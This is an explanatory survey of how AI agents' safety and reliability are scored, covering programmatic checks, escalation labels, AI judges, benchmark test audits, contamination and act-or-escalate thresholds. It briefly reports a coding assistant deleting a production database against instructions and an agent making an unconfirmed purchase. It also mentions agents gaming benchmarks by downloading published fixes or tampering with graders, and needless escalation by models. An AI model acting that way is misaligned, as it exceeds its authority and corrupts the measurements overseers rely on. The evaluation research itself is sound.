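# Programmatic checks, human labels and AI judges as sources of trustworthiness metrics for AI agents

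## Three ways to score an agent, and how to tell whether a score is valid

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as looking up an order, changing a booking, editing a file or moving money. It works in a loop, choosing a tool call, taking in the result and choosing again, until it finishes or hands the case to a person. An episode is one complete run on one task, and its transcript is the record of every message, tool call and tool result. The transcript may not match what happened in the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company behind the Claude models, describes a flight-booking agent whose last message confirms the booking, though the database may not contain a reservation.

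Agents with tools can do damage. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recall that an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Developers and their customers therefore want a number for how safely or dependably an agent behaves over many episodes. Such a number is a trustworthiness metric. The one that Rabanser and colleagues call compliance is typical. They fix a list of constraints, for example that the agent must not expose personal data or run destructive operations, and compute

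compliance = (tasks with no violation) / (all tasks).

The hard part of calculating this ratio is deciding, for each task, whether a violation occurred. In the suite, a language model makes that decision, and a companion metric for the severity of violations depends on it too.

Such a decision commonly comes from one of three sources. A programmatic check is a program that tests a stated condition on an episode or its result without using an AI model. If it tests only the final state, such as a database or a file, it is an outcome check. A task-level label is a judgement, usually made by a person and attached to the task in advance, of what the right behaviour would be. The escalation label, which marks whether the agent should hand the case to a human, matters most here. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade an episode or an answer. This division follows Sarkar (2026), who sorts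 signals in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* by what makes each one trustworthy, because they fail in different ways and need different audits.

A metric's name does not show whether its scores come from a programmatic check, human labels or an AI judge. Sarkar gives the example of "grounding", which measures whether an answer is based on the source it cites. A program can estimate this by counting the words that the answer and the source share. If a developer replaces the word count with a language model, the metric keeps its name but now depends on an AI judge.

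People also read finished episodes and give their own verdicts. Researchers use these verdicts, called human reference labels, as the standard for testing the other scorers. An escalation label, by contrast, exists before the agent acts.

### One refund, several verdicts

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent. Under the shop's policy, the agent can refund up to $200 and must pass larger requests to a member of staff. A customer asks for $400 back on a damaged table. The agent refunds the $400 and sends a polite confirmation. The shop wants to know whether its agent is safe.

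A format check might test whether the refund call contains a valid order number, a numeric amount and a reason. All three are there, so the episode passes. The check needs only the tool call and a description of the required format. A programmer writes the check once, and running it costs almost nothing.

A limit check compares the amount with 200 and fails the episode. Somebody has to find the limit in the policy, write it into the code and update the code when the policy changes. Anthropic's guide sketches a similar test for a support agent, in which the refund call must carry an amount of at most $100 and the database must show the refund as processed. If the program tests each refund call separately, an agent that pays $200 twice will pass, whereas a check on the total paid would catch it. If a manager had approved this refund by telephone, the limit check would fail the episode even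 though nobody did anything wrong.

To create an escalation label, a member of staff looks at the $400 request before the run and marks it "should go to a human". Scoring then compares the label with whether the agent escalated. It did not, so the episode fails. The comparison takes little effort, but labeling takes more: Sarkar notes that labels in regulated fields typically require expert annotation, and experts may contest them. One employee might escalate the table, and another might expect the agent to offer $200 and stop there. The score also reflects only whether the agent handed over the case. An agent that paid the $400 and then passed the case to a human would pass, while one that courteously refused to pay, without escalating, would fail just like the agent that gave the money away.

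The AI judge's verdict depends on what is in its prompt. Suppose the shop supplies only the transcript and asks whether the agent handled the request well. The transcript shows a completed payment and a polite message but not the $200 limit, so the judge will probably pass the episode. If the shop adds the policy document, the judge has the information it needs to fail the episode, though it might still not apply the rule.

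An AI judge doesn't need anyone to write rules or label tasks, and it is cheap to run. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) paid $5.10 to run a judge with the policy document on 2,160 customer-service episodes, or about a quarter of a cent each. Checking whether the verdicts can be trusted costs more. Anthropic advises developers to calibrate such judges closely against human experts, whose time is expensive and slow to get.

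| Scorer | Verdict on the $400 refund | Information needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | Pass | Tool call, required format | Writing the program once |
| Limit check | Fail | Amount paid, limit as a number | Turning policy into code and keeping it current |
| Escalation label | Fail | Label made before the run, whether the agent escalated | Expert time for every task |
| AI judge, transcript only | Probably pass | Transcript | A model call per episode, plus calibration |
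| AI judge with policy | Fail, if it applies the limit | Transcript, policy document | A longer model call per episode, plus calibration |

These scorers all worked correctly. The refund call was well formed, and the reply was polite. But if the shop reports that 98% of its agent's episodes "passed", the figure means little unless the shop also says which scorer it used.

The information in the third column also limits where a scorer can run. Every task in a test set can have an escalation label, but nobody has labelled the requests that live customers send. Im gives this as the reason deployed services turn to AI judges. AI judges therefore tend to be used where there is the least to check them against.

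### False passes, repeatability and validity

A false pass occurs when a scorer passes an episode that the human reference labels fail. A false fail is the reverse. If the shop treats its format check as a safety score, the $400 refund is a false pass. The refund that the manager approved by telephone was a false fail for the limit check. A scorer's overall accuracy counts both errors together, although they usually differ in harm. A false fail wastes a reviewer's time, while a false pass means the shop loses the money and has no reason to investigate.

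Repeatability is how often a scorer gives the same verdict when it rescores the same episode. A programmatic check should give the same verdict every time on fixed input, but an AI judge may not, because a language model samples its output.

Repeatability is a property of the scorer and is easily confused with the agent's reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measure one side of agent reliability by running each task several times, taking the share p of runs that succeed, and computing (2p − 1)². The result is 0 for an agent that succeeds in half its runs and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, so an agent that wrongly hands out $400 on every run counts as perfectly consistent. To measure a judge's repeatability, a tester has it score the same transcript twice. If the tester reruns the agent as well, a change in the score could come from either the agent or the judge.

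High repeatability is weak evidence that a judge's scores are valid. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes the extreme case of a judge that compares two answers and always picks the one in position A. Its repeatability is perfect, but its verdicts don't depend on the quality of the answers. In the shop, a judge that passes every polite reply would likewise pass the $400 refund every time.

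*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction from social science between random error, which makes repeated measurements inconsistent, and systematic error, which pushes results the same way each time. Repeating a measurement exposes only the random error. Running a biased judge five times and taking the majority verdict therefore reduces random error but leaves the bias. A judge can be consistent and still disagree with the benchmark. Im's judge, for example, repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of episodes but matched the benchmark's scoring on 56.2%.

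A score has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. The term comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wanted a way to defend tests of attributes such as anxiety, where no single observation settles who has the attribute and how much of it. Their paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argues that construct validity needs investigating whenever no available criterion is accepted as entirely adequate to define the quality being measured. Some parts of agent safety don't have this problem, since nobody disputes whether $400 exceeds $200. But judging whether an agent "acted within its competence" or "treated the customer fairly" is much more like measuring anxiety than comparing two numbers.

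Cronbach and Meehl also questioned whether the criterion should automatically be trusted over the test. They imagine a psychologist who treats a patient's counting the dots in a test figure as a sign of compulsive rigidity, and who checks this against a psychiatrist's rating. The psychiatrist based the rating partly on seeing the patient straighten a desk blotter, and it is hard to see why that should count as better evidence than counting dots. Human reference labels on agent episodes are usually the best standard available, but like the psychiatrist's rating, they are still somebody's interpretation, in this case of a transcript.

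A measure can become more trustworthy than the standard first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first took seriously because its readings roughly matched what felt hot to the touch. The readings then proved more regular than touch, with steady melting points and a near-linear relation to gas pressure, and a theory of heat later explained why. People might one day have similar grounds to trust an automatic scorer over its human labellers, but they would need a comparable body of evidence, and a high agreement rate with those same labellers would be only the first part of it.

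Forty years later, the psychologist Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test itself. The same format check is therefore valid as a measure of format but invalid as a measure of safety. Messick names two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the measure leaves out parts of the property. A safety score built from the format check alone is an extreme example. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something unrelated to the property affects the score, as politeness would if it made unsafe episodes easier to pass. Messick describes this excess variance as reliable, so a repeatability test will not find it.

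Safety metrics are especially prone to error because they are two steps removed from safety itself. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls them a proxy of a proxy, because researchers first reduce an abstract idea of safety to a set of scenarios, then reduce those to model outputs and numbers. In the shop, "safe" becomes "keeps to the refund limit in these fifty test requests", and then "the judge returned a pass". An error at either step carries through to the metric, even if the other step is flawless.

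Adding scorers does not necessarily help. Five judges that all receive the transcript without the policy may well agree that the refund went smoothly, even if it broke the policy. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) describes such a panel's agreement on a distorted signal as "agreement on distortion."

### Kappa, worked once

Most studies that compare a scorer with people report some measure of agreement, but percent agreement can mislead badly when failures are rare. Suppose human reviewers find 10 of 100 episodes unsafe, and an AI judge flags 5, including 3 of those 10.

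| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: unsafe | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Humans: safe | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Judge and humans agree on 3 + 88 = 91 episodes, so raw agreement is 91%. That sounds good until one asks what unrelated verdicts would have produced. If the judge had flagged 5% of episodes at random, both sides would have called an episode unsafe 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time and safe 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 86%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could have been:

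κ = (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 0.36.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed all 100 episodes without analyzing them would reach 90% raw agreement, one point below the real judge, but its kappa would be 0. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching text on the statistic, gives a similar example in which an observer who always answers "No" agrees with a colleague 80% of the time.

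The important figure for the shop is in the top row, which shows that the judge missed 7 of the 10 unsafe episodes. A report could give this false-pass rate as 7% of all episodes or 70% of the unsafe ones, so readers need to check the denominator. The judge would also put compliance at 95% instead of the correct 90%. But even a judge that gets compliance right can fail to find the unsafe episodes. If it flagged ten harmless episodes and no unsafe ones, it would still report 90%.

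On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, 0.36 is "fair", the label for values from 0.21 to 0.40. Caban objects that the scale comes from behavioural science, where the raters are human, and has no special authority for AI judges. For scores that decide whether a system goes into use, Caban proposes at least 0.80 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. The estimate of 0.36 is also imprecise. With the standard error given in the York text, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.76, so it is hard to distinguish this judge from chance with a hundred episodes that include only ten failures.

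Kappa has limitations too. It treats the two raters symmetrically, so if the judge had missed 2 unsafe episodes and wrongly flagged 7 safe ones, instead of missing 7 and wrongly flagging 2, kappa would still be 0.36, although most teams would much prefer that judge. Kappa also changes with the share of unsafe episodes. By the York text's formula, two raters who are each right 90% of the time, whatever the episode, have a kappa of 0.64 if half the episodes are unsafe, 0.39 if a tenth are, and 0.07 if one in a hundred is. Values from test sets with different failure rates are therefore not directly comparable. As Caban points out, Cohen's version also assumes the same two raters on every item, and panels with changing members need other statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

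Evidence about scorers comes from several kinds of study, which answer different questions about the refund example. Auditors of programmatic checks look for failures the checks miss, such as the second $200 payment. Researchers who study labelling give the $400 request to several people and count how many would escalate it. In a bias experiment, researchers keep the payment fixed and rewrite only the reply, so any change in the judge's verdict must come from the wording, but the experiment doesn't show how often polite overpayments happen. Agreement studies measure how often a scorer matches human labels on a given mix of episodes, but they usually don't explain the mismatches, and errors in the human labels make the results less reliable. When researchers run several scorers on the same episodes, they can see which failures each one misses. An agent trained or steered by a score may change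 its behaviour to suit the score, a problem that reports from live use cover and a fixed set of transcripts cannot. Statisticians work out how far a small sample of human labels can correct a compliance figure like the 95% above, even when nobody knows which nine episodes the judge got wrong.

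## Audits of programmatic checks

A programmatic check is repeatable but can still give the wrong verdict. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from coding benchmarks, because several teams have rechecked the same few hundred tasks to see whether the tests graded them correctly.

### Grading by hidden tests

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, builds its tasks from bugs that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already fixed. In such a project, users describe bugs in reports called issues. Someone who wants to fix one submits a code change, or patch, in a pull request, usually with new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. The benchmark gives an agent the issue and the code from before the fix, and the agent writes its own patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the patch has to pass all of them.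 One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else.

The new tests were written to confirm one particular fix, but the benchmark uses them to judge every other fix an agent might come up with. A too-strict test requires a detail that the issue doesn't specify, such as the exact wording of an error message. A too-broad test checks for features beyond those requested in the issue. Both produce false fails. A low-coverage test leaves part of the requested behaviour unchecked, so an incomplete patch can get a false pass.

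In an audit, experts reread the tasks, the tests and some of the failed attempts, and decide whether the verdicts were right. False passes are easier to prove than false fails. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that one wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak, but a patch that fails may still be correct. To find out, someone has to compare it with the issue, which is written in ordinary prose.

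### Tests that reject working code

In 2024, OpenAI tried to filter out SWE-bench tasks with bad tests by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard score in model launches. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best result rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), OpenAI examined whether the models or the tests were causing the slowdown.

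The auditors took the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's own models, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had tests that were too strict, 18.8% had tests that were too broad, and 5.1% had other problems.

One of the too-strict tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. In the issue, a user asked for pylint's diagrams to show the types programmers had declared for their variables. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. An agent can produce exactly the diagram the user wanted and still fail, because the test file crashes on its import line before any test runs.

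The example of too-broad tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. A user reported that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic missed the root x = 0. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues with the same function, but the task description mentions only the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root but failed the tests for the other two issues.

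The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI picked because a strong model, o3, kept failing them, and tests that reject working code cause such failures. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the true number could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. The audit also provides little evidence about false passes, since tests that are too easy to pass would mostly belong to tasks that o3 solved, which the auditors left out.

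Even 16% is well above the estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. One reason it gave was that maintainers had merged the original fixes. That is good evidence that those fixes worked, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept a different working fix.

Aggarwal and Hu used AI judges to estimate how many of the 500 tasks had tests that were too strict. Two models from different companies read each issue and its tests and decided whether some reasonable fix would fail the tests. A task counted as too strict only if both judges flagged it. On tasks where the answer was already known, both judges flagged 89% of the too-strict cases and 4% of the sound ones. On the full benchmark, they both flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The 30 best agents on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the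 rest.

These judges may be less accurate on the full benchmark than on the known cases, which were mostly clear-cut. The kappa between them fell from 0.82 on the known cases to 0.61 on the 500 tasks, though part of that fall could come from the smaller share of flagged tasks. Aggarwal and Hu therefore also tested the flags by running code. They had a model loosen only the disputed requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests for flagged tasks, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed there. The difference supports the flags but doesn't prove that every newly passing patch was correct, and one of the loosened pylint tests would accept some wrong answers.

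A stricter method of audit requires auditors to demonstrate each flaw, rather than rely on judgement alone. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies it to SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. To show that a test was too strict, AI auditors had to write an alternative fix and run it to confirm that the test rejected it. They judged the tests too strict on 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%). The auditors still had to judge whether the alternative fix was valid, and one of the two model families disagreed on 128 of the tasks.

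### The replacement benchmark

After its first audit, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with larger tasks and a written list of requirements for each. OpenAI retracted that advice five months later, in July 2026, when it reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

This time an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents explored the code, ran tests and studied typical failures, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30%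 of the benchmark is broken.

Most of the flaws were of four types: overly strict tests, low-coverage tests, prompts that leave out requirements the hidden tests enforce, and prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour. Some flaws were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an OpenLibrary task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

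The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' flaw categories in 74% of cases. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. This was the most common label among the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both would miss any flaws in those tasks.

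The best model's score on the 731 tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, the model must have passed some of them. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. The agents' count left 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken ones. The engineers' count left 482, which raises the minimum to 105. A low-coverage test is easy to pass, and a model may pass a too-strict test by guessing or remembering the missing detail.

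Scale AI has since gone through all 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags from two AI-assisted audits. When a requirement was missing, the engineers added it to the instructions and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, then had to solve the task from the new text. In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the old instructions led them to report "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". None of the agents tested on the old version had solved it. Once the instructions said to drop the ".app" ending, every frontier system solved it, which is very direct evidence that the earlier failures were false fails.

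In all, the team repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark. This is more than double OpenAI's 30%, but for 228 of the tasks the only specific repair was technical, usually a change to which test files the grader ran. The other 252 make up 34% of the benchmark, close to the engineers' figure in OpenAI's audit, although the two lists may not contain the same tasks.

OpenAI concluded that experienced developers should write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. This may help with tests written for another purpose, but *TestJack* (2026) found unclear prompts in purpose-written benchmarks too. In DeepSWE, whose prompts were written from scratch and reviewed, 29 of 113 tasks had at least one requirement that the prompt didn't state and that most successful models skipped.

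### Tests that accept broken code

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of a false pass from Django, a framework for building websites. The task changes the output of a function called `escape()`, and another function, `urlize()`, must handle the new output. The tests check only `escape()`, so a patch that changes only `escape()` passes even though it leaves `urlize()` broken. Dan and colleagues found a more extreme case in SWE-Bench Pro, where the task was to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests covered only error cases, so they passed a cache that stored nothing and never found anything.

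To find wrong patches that a benchmark counted as correct, researchers write extra tests and rerun patches that had already passed. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 such patches in SWE-bench Verified results, and correcting for them changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) also generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. Aggarwal and Hu report that its tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents.

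False passes raise scores and false fails lower them, but the two can't be assumed to cancel out, because they affect different tasks and agents. All 30 agents changed rank under the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*, and 28 of 30 would change rank if every patch that Aggarwal and Hu rescued counted as correct. Fixing one kind of error can also introduce the other, because a new test meant to catch bad patches may be too strict, and a loosened test may let bad patches through.

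Weak checks are also common outside ordinary bug fixing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks with a checklist that separates outcome validity from task validity. Outcome validity means that the check passes exactly when the agent succeeded at the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed exactly when it has the ability being tested. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity.

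Their best-known example comes from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks without knowing any airline rules. It scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Likewise, in the refund example, an agent that never answered a customer would score perfectly on staying under the $200 limit.

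The same assessment found that KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. It tested each program on different numbers but never on data of a different shape or memory layout. Checks can also become inaccurate over time even if nobody edits them. In the browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, which understated one agent's performance by 28 points.

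### Passing the tests and passing review

A patch can fix the bug and still be one that no maintainer would want. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

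METR divided each acceptance rate by 68% to allow for this strictness. Even so, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, and models scored 24 percentage points lower on average when judged by maintainers than by tests. Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so they were false passes regardless of what the score is meant to measure. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Those count as test errors only if the score is meant to measure whether a patch is ready to merge.

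The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be a different size for current models. METR also found a valid patch among those the tests rejected in only 1 of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with the audits that found tests too strict, but with so few issues the true rate could be close to a fifth, and the maintainers required more than working code.

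Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' question, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what would make them refuse a patch. A patch that fails any of these blocking criteria scores zero. Hidden tests cover behaviour, and a program checks that the patch stays within set limits on size and files. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, since a test that passes on broken code has not detected the bug. To avoid failures like the one in pylint, a language model can adapt the hidden tests to the function names the agent chose. An AI judge scores qualities such as readability.

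Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) adds larger tasks and stricter criteria. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in neighbouring code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, with 45.5%. Cognition also departed from the original developers' solutions in 80% of the tasks, partly because its reviews kept finding subtle errors in them.

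This approach narrows the gap that METR measured, but it brings in people's taste and an AI judge's possible errors. In one task, models' code printed exactly the right messages but failed a blocking criterion, because a maintainer expected the messages to be written in a way that would be safer if the code changed later. Cognition's evidence for its grading accuracy is also hard to assess. The first announcement gives 81% in one place as the reduction in false passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as the reduction in all grading errors. The company doesn't plan to release the tasks, so outsiders can't do the kind of audit that exposed problems in the earlier benchmarks.

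### Correct checks, contaminated scores

Keeping tasks private helps prevent contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. Rereading the tests won't reveal contamination, because a test can correctly confirm that a bug is fixed even if the model saw the solution in training. The score then no longer measures how well the model fixes bugs it hasn't seen before.

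OpenAI tested SWE-bench Verified for contamination by having one model question others. GPT-5 received the details of each task, including the solution, and had 15 turns to get the same details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. An AI judge rated how much each reply revealed, and another judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's ID. These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this affected their scores.

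Contamination makes too-strict tests more harmful, because a model that has memorized the published code passes them while a skilled engineer who fixes the problem differently fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

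Scale AI tried to prevent contamination in SWE-Bench Pro by choosing public code under licences that make companies less likely to train on it (Scale Labs, *SWE-Bench Pro*). However, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a footnote to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score mentioning evidence of memorisation. The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in Scale AI's repaired version, but some of that may still be memorisation because the public fixes are older than the models. Agents can also game a test, for instance by downloading the published fix or tampering with the grading software.

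Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A benchmark's publisher would have to report what reviewers found, which hidden requirements the tests assume, how it checked for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI's two audits would not meet this standard because OpenAI published the overall rates but not its verdict on each task.

### The condition as written

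A programmatic check establishes only that the condition somebody wrote down was true. CVE-Bench, another benchmark that Zhu and colleagues examined, tests whether agents can break into websites. One kind of attack uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause and extracts information from the delay. The original grader recorded a successful attack if that command appeared in the database log. An agent could therefore pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused, and this overstated performance by 32.5%.

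A pass on SWE-bench likewise shows that a patch passed a particular list of tests in a particular software environment. If the shop checks only its final balance, it learns that the money is still there, but not whether the agent tried to pay it out.

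## Studies of how people label when an agent should act, ask or escalate

An escalation label records whether the agent should have tried to make the payment at all. Such labels can be turned into a score by counting them, but the score is harder to interpret than to calculate, because people disagree about the labels and a label that is right for one agent can be wrong for a more capable one.

### From labels to rates

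Suppose staff at the shop label 100 test requests and mark 20 of them for escalation. Two agents then work through the set.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated, as labelled | 15 | 19 |
| Handled, but labelled for escalation | 5 | 1 |
| Escalated, but labelled for handling | 10 | 21 |
| Handled, as labelled | 70 | 59 |
| Escalation precision | 15/25 = 60% | 19/40 = 48% |
| Escalation recall | 15/20 = 75% | 19/20 = 95% |
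| Missed escalation rate | 5/20 = 25% | 1/20 = 5% |
| Needless escalation rate | 10/80 = 13% | 21/80 = 26% |

Escalation precision is the share of an agent's escalations that were labelled for escalation. Escalation recall is the share of cases labelled for escalation that the agent did escalate, and the missed escalation rate is the share it did not. The needless escalation rate is the share of the 80 requests the agent should have handled alone that it escalated. Agent A wastes less staff time and Agent B lets fewer risky requests through, so the choice between them depends on how serious each kind of error is.

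Some metrics have such a view built in. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask a person for missing information. It combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so an agent that asks fifty questions per task can't score well. On the shop's figures, this formula puts Agent A ahead, 0.67 to 0.63. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) gives 1 point for each correct decision and subtracts 1 for a needless escalation and 5 for a missed one, which puts Agent B ahead, 52 points to 50.

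The healthcare benchmark's 5-to-1 penalty ratio is effectively 3 to 1, because either error also forfeits the point for a correct decision. A missed escalation therefore lowers the score by 6 points and a needless one by 2. The designers chose 5 to 1 to express an aversion to missed handoffs, not to estimate clinical harm or staffing costs, and they also tried ratios from 1 to 1 up to 20 to 1.

Precision also depends on how common escalation cases are. They make up 130 of the healthcare benchmark's 400 episodes, or 32.5%. If only 2% of the shop's live requests needed a person and Agent A's error rates stayed the same, Agent A would make 15 correct escalations and about 122 needless ones per 1,000 requests. Its precision would fall from 60% to 11%.

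Needless escalation can rise sharply while overall accuracy changes little. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) had eight models decide whether to cooperate with a workplace request, refuse it or escalate it. When three specialist agents advised a fourth, which made the decision, average accuracy was 55%, compared with 59% for a single model answering directly, but the needless escalation rate rose from 3.8% to 28.3%. A model can also avoid needless escalation and still decide poorly. One small Qwen model never escalated needlessly when it answered alone, but it chose the right response in only 41% of cases.

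### When escalating is worth the cost

The question behind an escalation label can be put as a comparison of costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, write p for the chance that the agent's decision is right. Escalating costs c_e, the time of the person who takes over, and a wrong action costs c_w. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating is therefore cheaper when c_e < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

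p < 1 − c_e / c_w.

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4 = 75%. With the loss from an escalation set at 1 unit, an agent that is right 70% of the time has an expected loss from errors of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units, so it should escalate. An agent that is right 90% of the time has an expected loss of 0.4 units and should handle the same task itself, so no single label is correct for both agents.

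The derivation assumes that the person who takes over is always right. If the shop's staff also made mistakes in 10% of these cases, an escalation would cost c_e + 0.1 × c_w. The threshold would fall to 65%, so the agent that is right 70% of the time should act. The rule also requires the agent to estimate p accurately. If an agent is right 70% of the time but estimates p at 80%, it will act when it should escalate under the 75% threshold.

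A label based on this comparison is competence-based, and it goes out of date as agents improve. If staff labelled the test set with the 70% agent in mind, the test would count missed escalations against the 90% agent for tasks it should have handled. An authority-based label depends on a rule about who may decide. The $400 refund has to go to staff even if the agent would judge it correctly 999 times in 1,000. This kind of label goes out of date only when the shop changes its policy, so the shop can tell when that happens.

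An agent may also have to stop because it lacks a fact. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the final report archived when two files have that name. Even if the agent is able and allowed to archive either file, it doesn't know which one the user means. The benchmark therefore has separate labels for asking permission and requesting information. It also matters whom the agent asks. The shop's customer can say which table arrived damaged but can't authorise a $400 refund, so "ask the user" and "escalate to staff" should be separate labels.

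### Where models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the threshold that each of eight models, from four families, uses in practice to decide whether to act or escalate. The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person. The experiment also used a set of moral dilemmas as a side check.

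The prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple predictive rule for cases of that kind, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied the stated accuracy and fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates. They took the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time as its implicit threshold.

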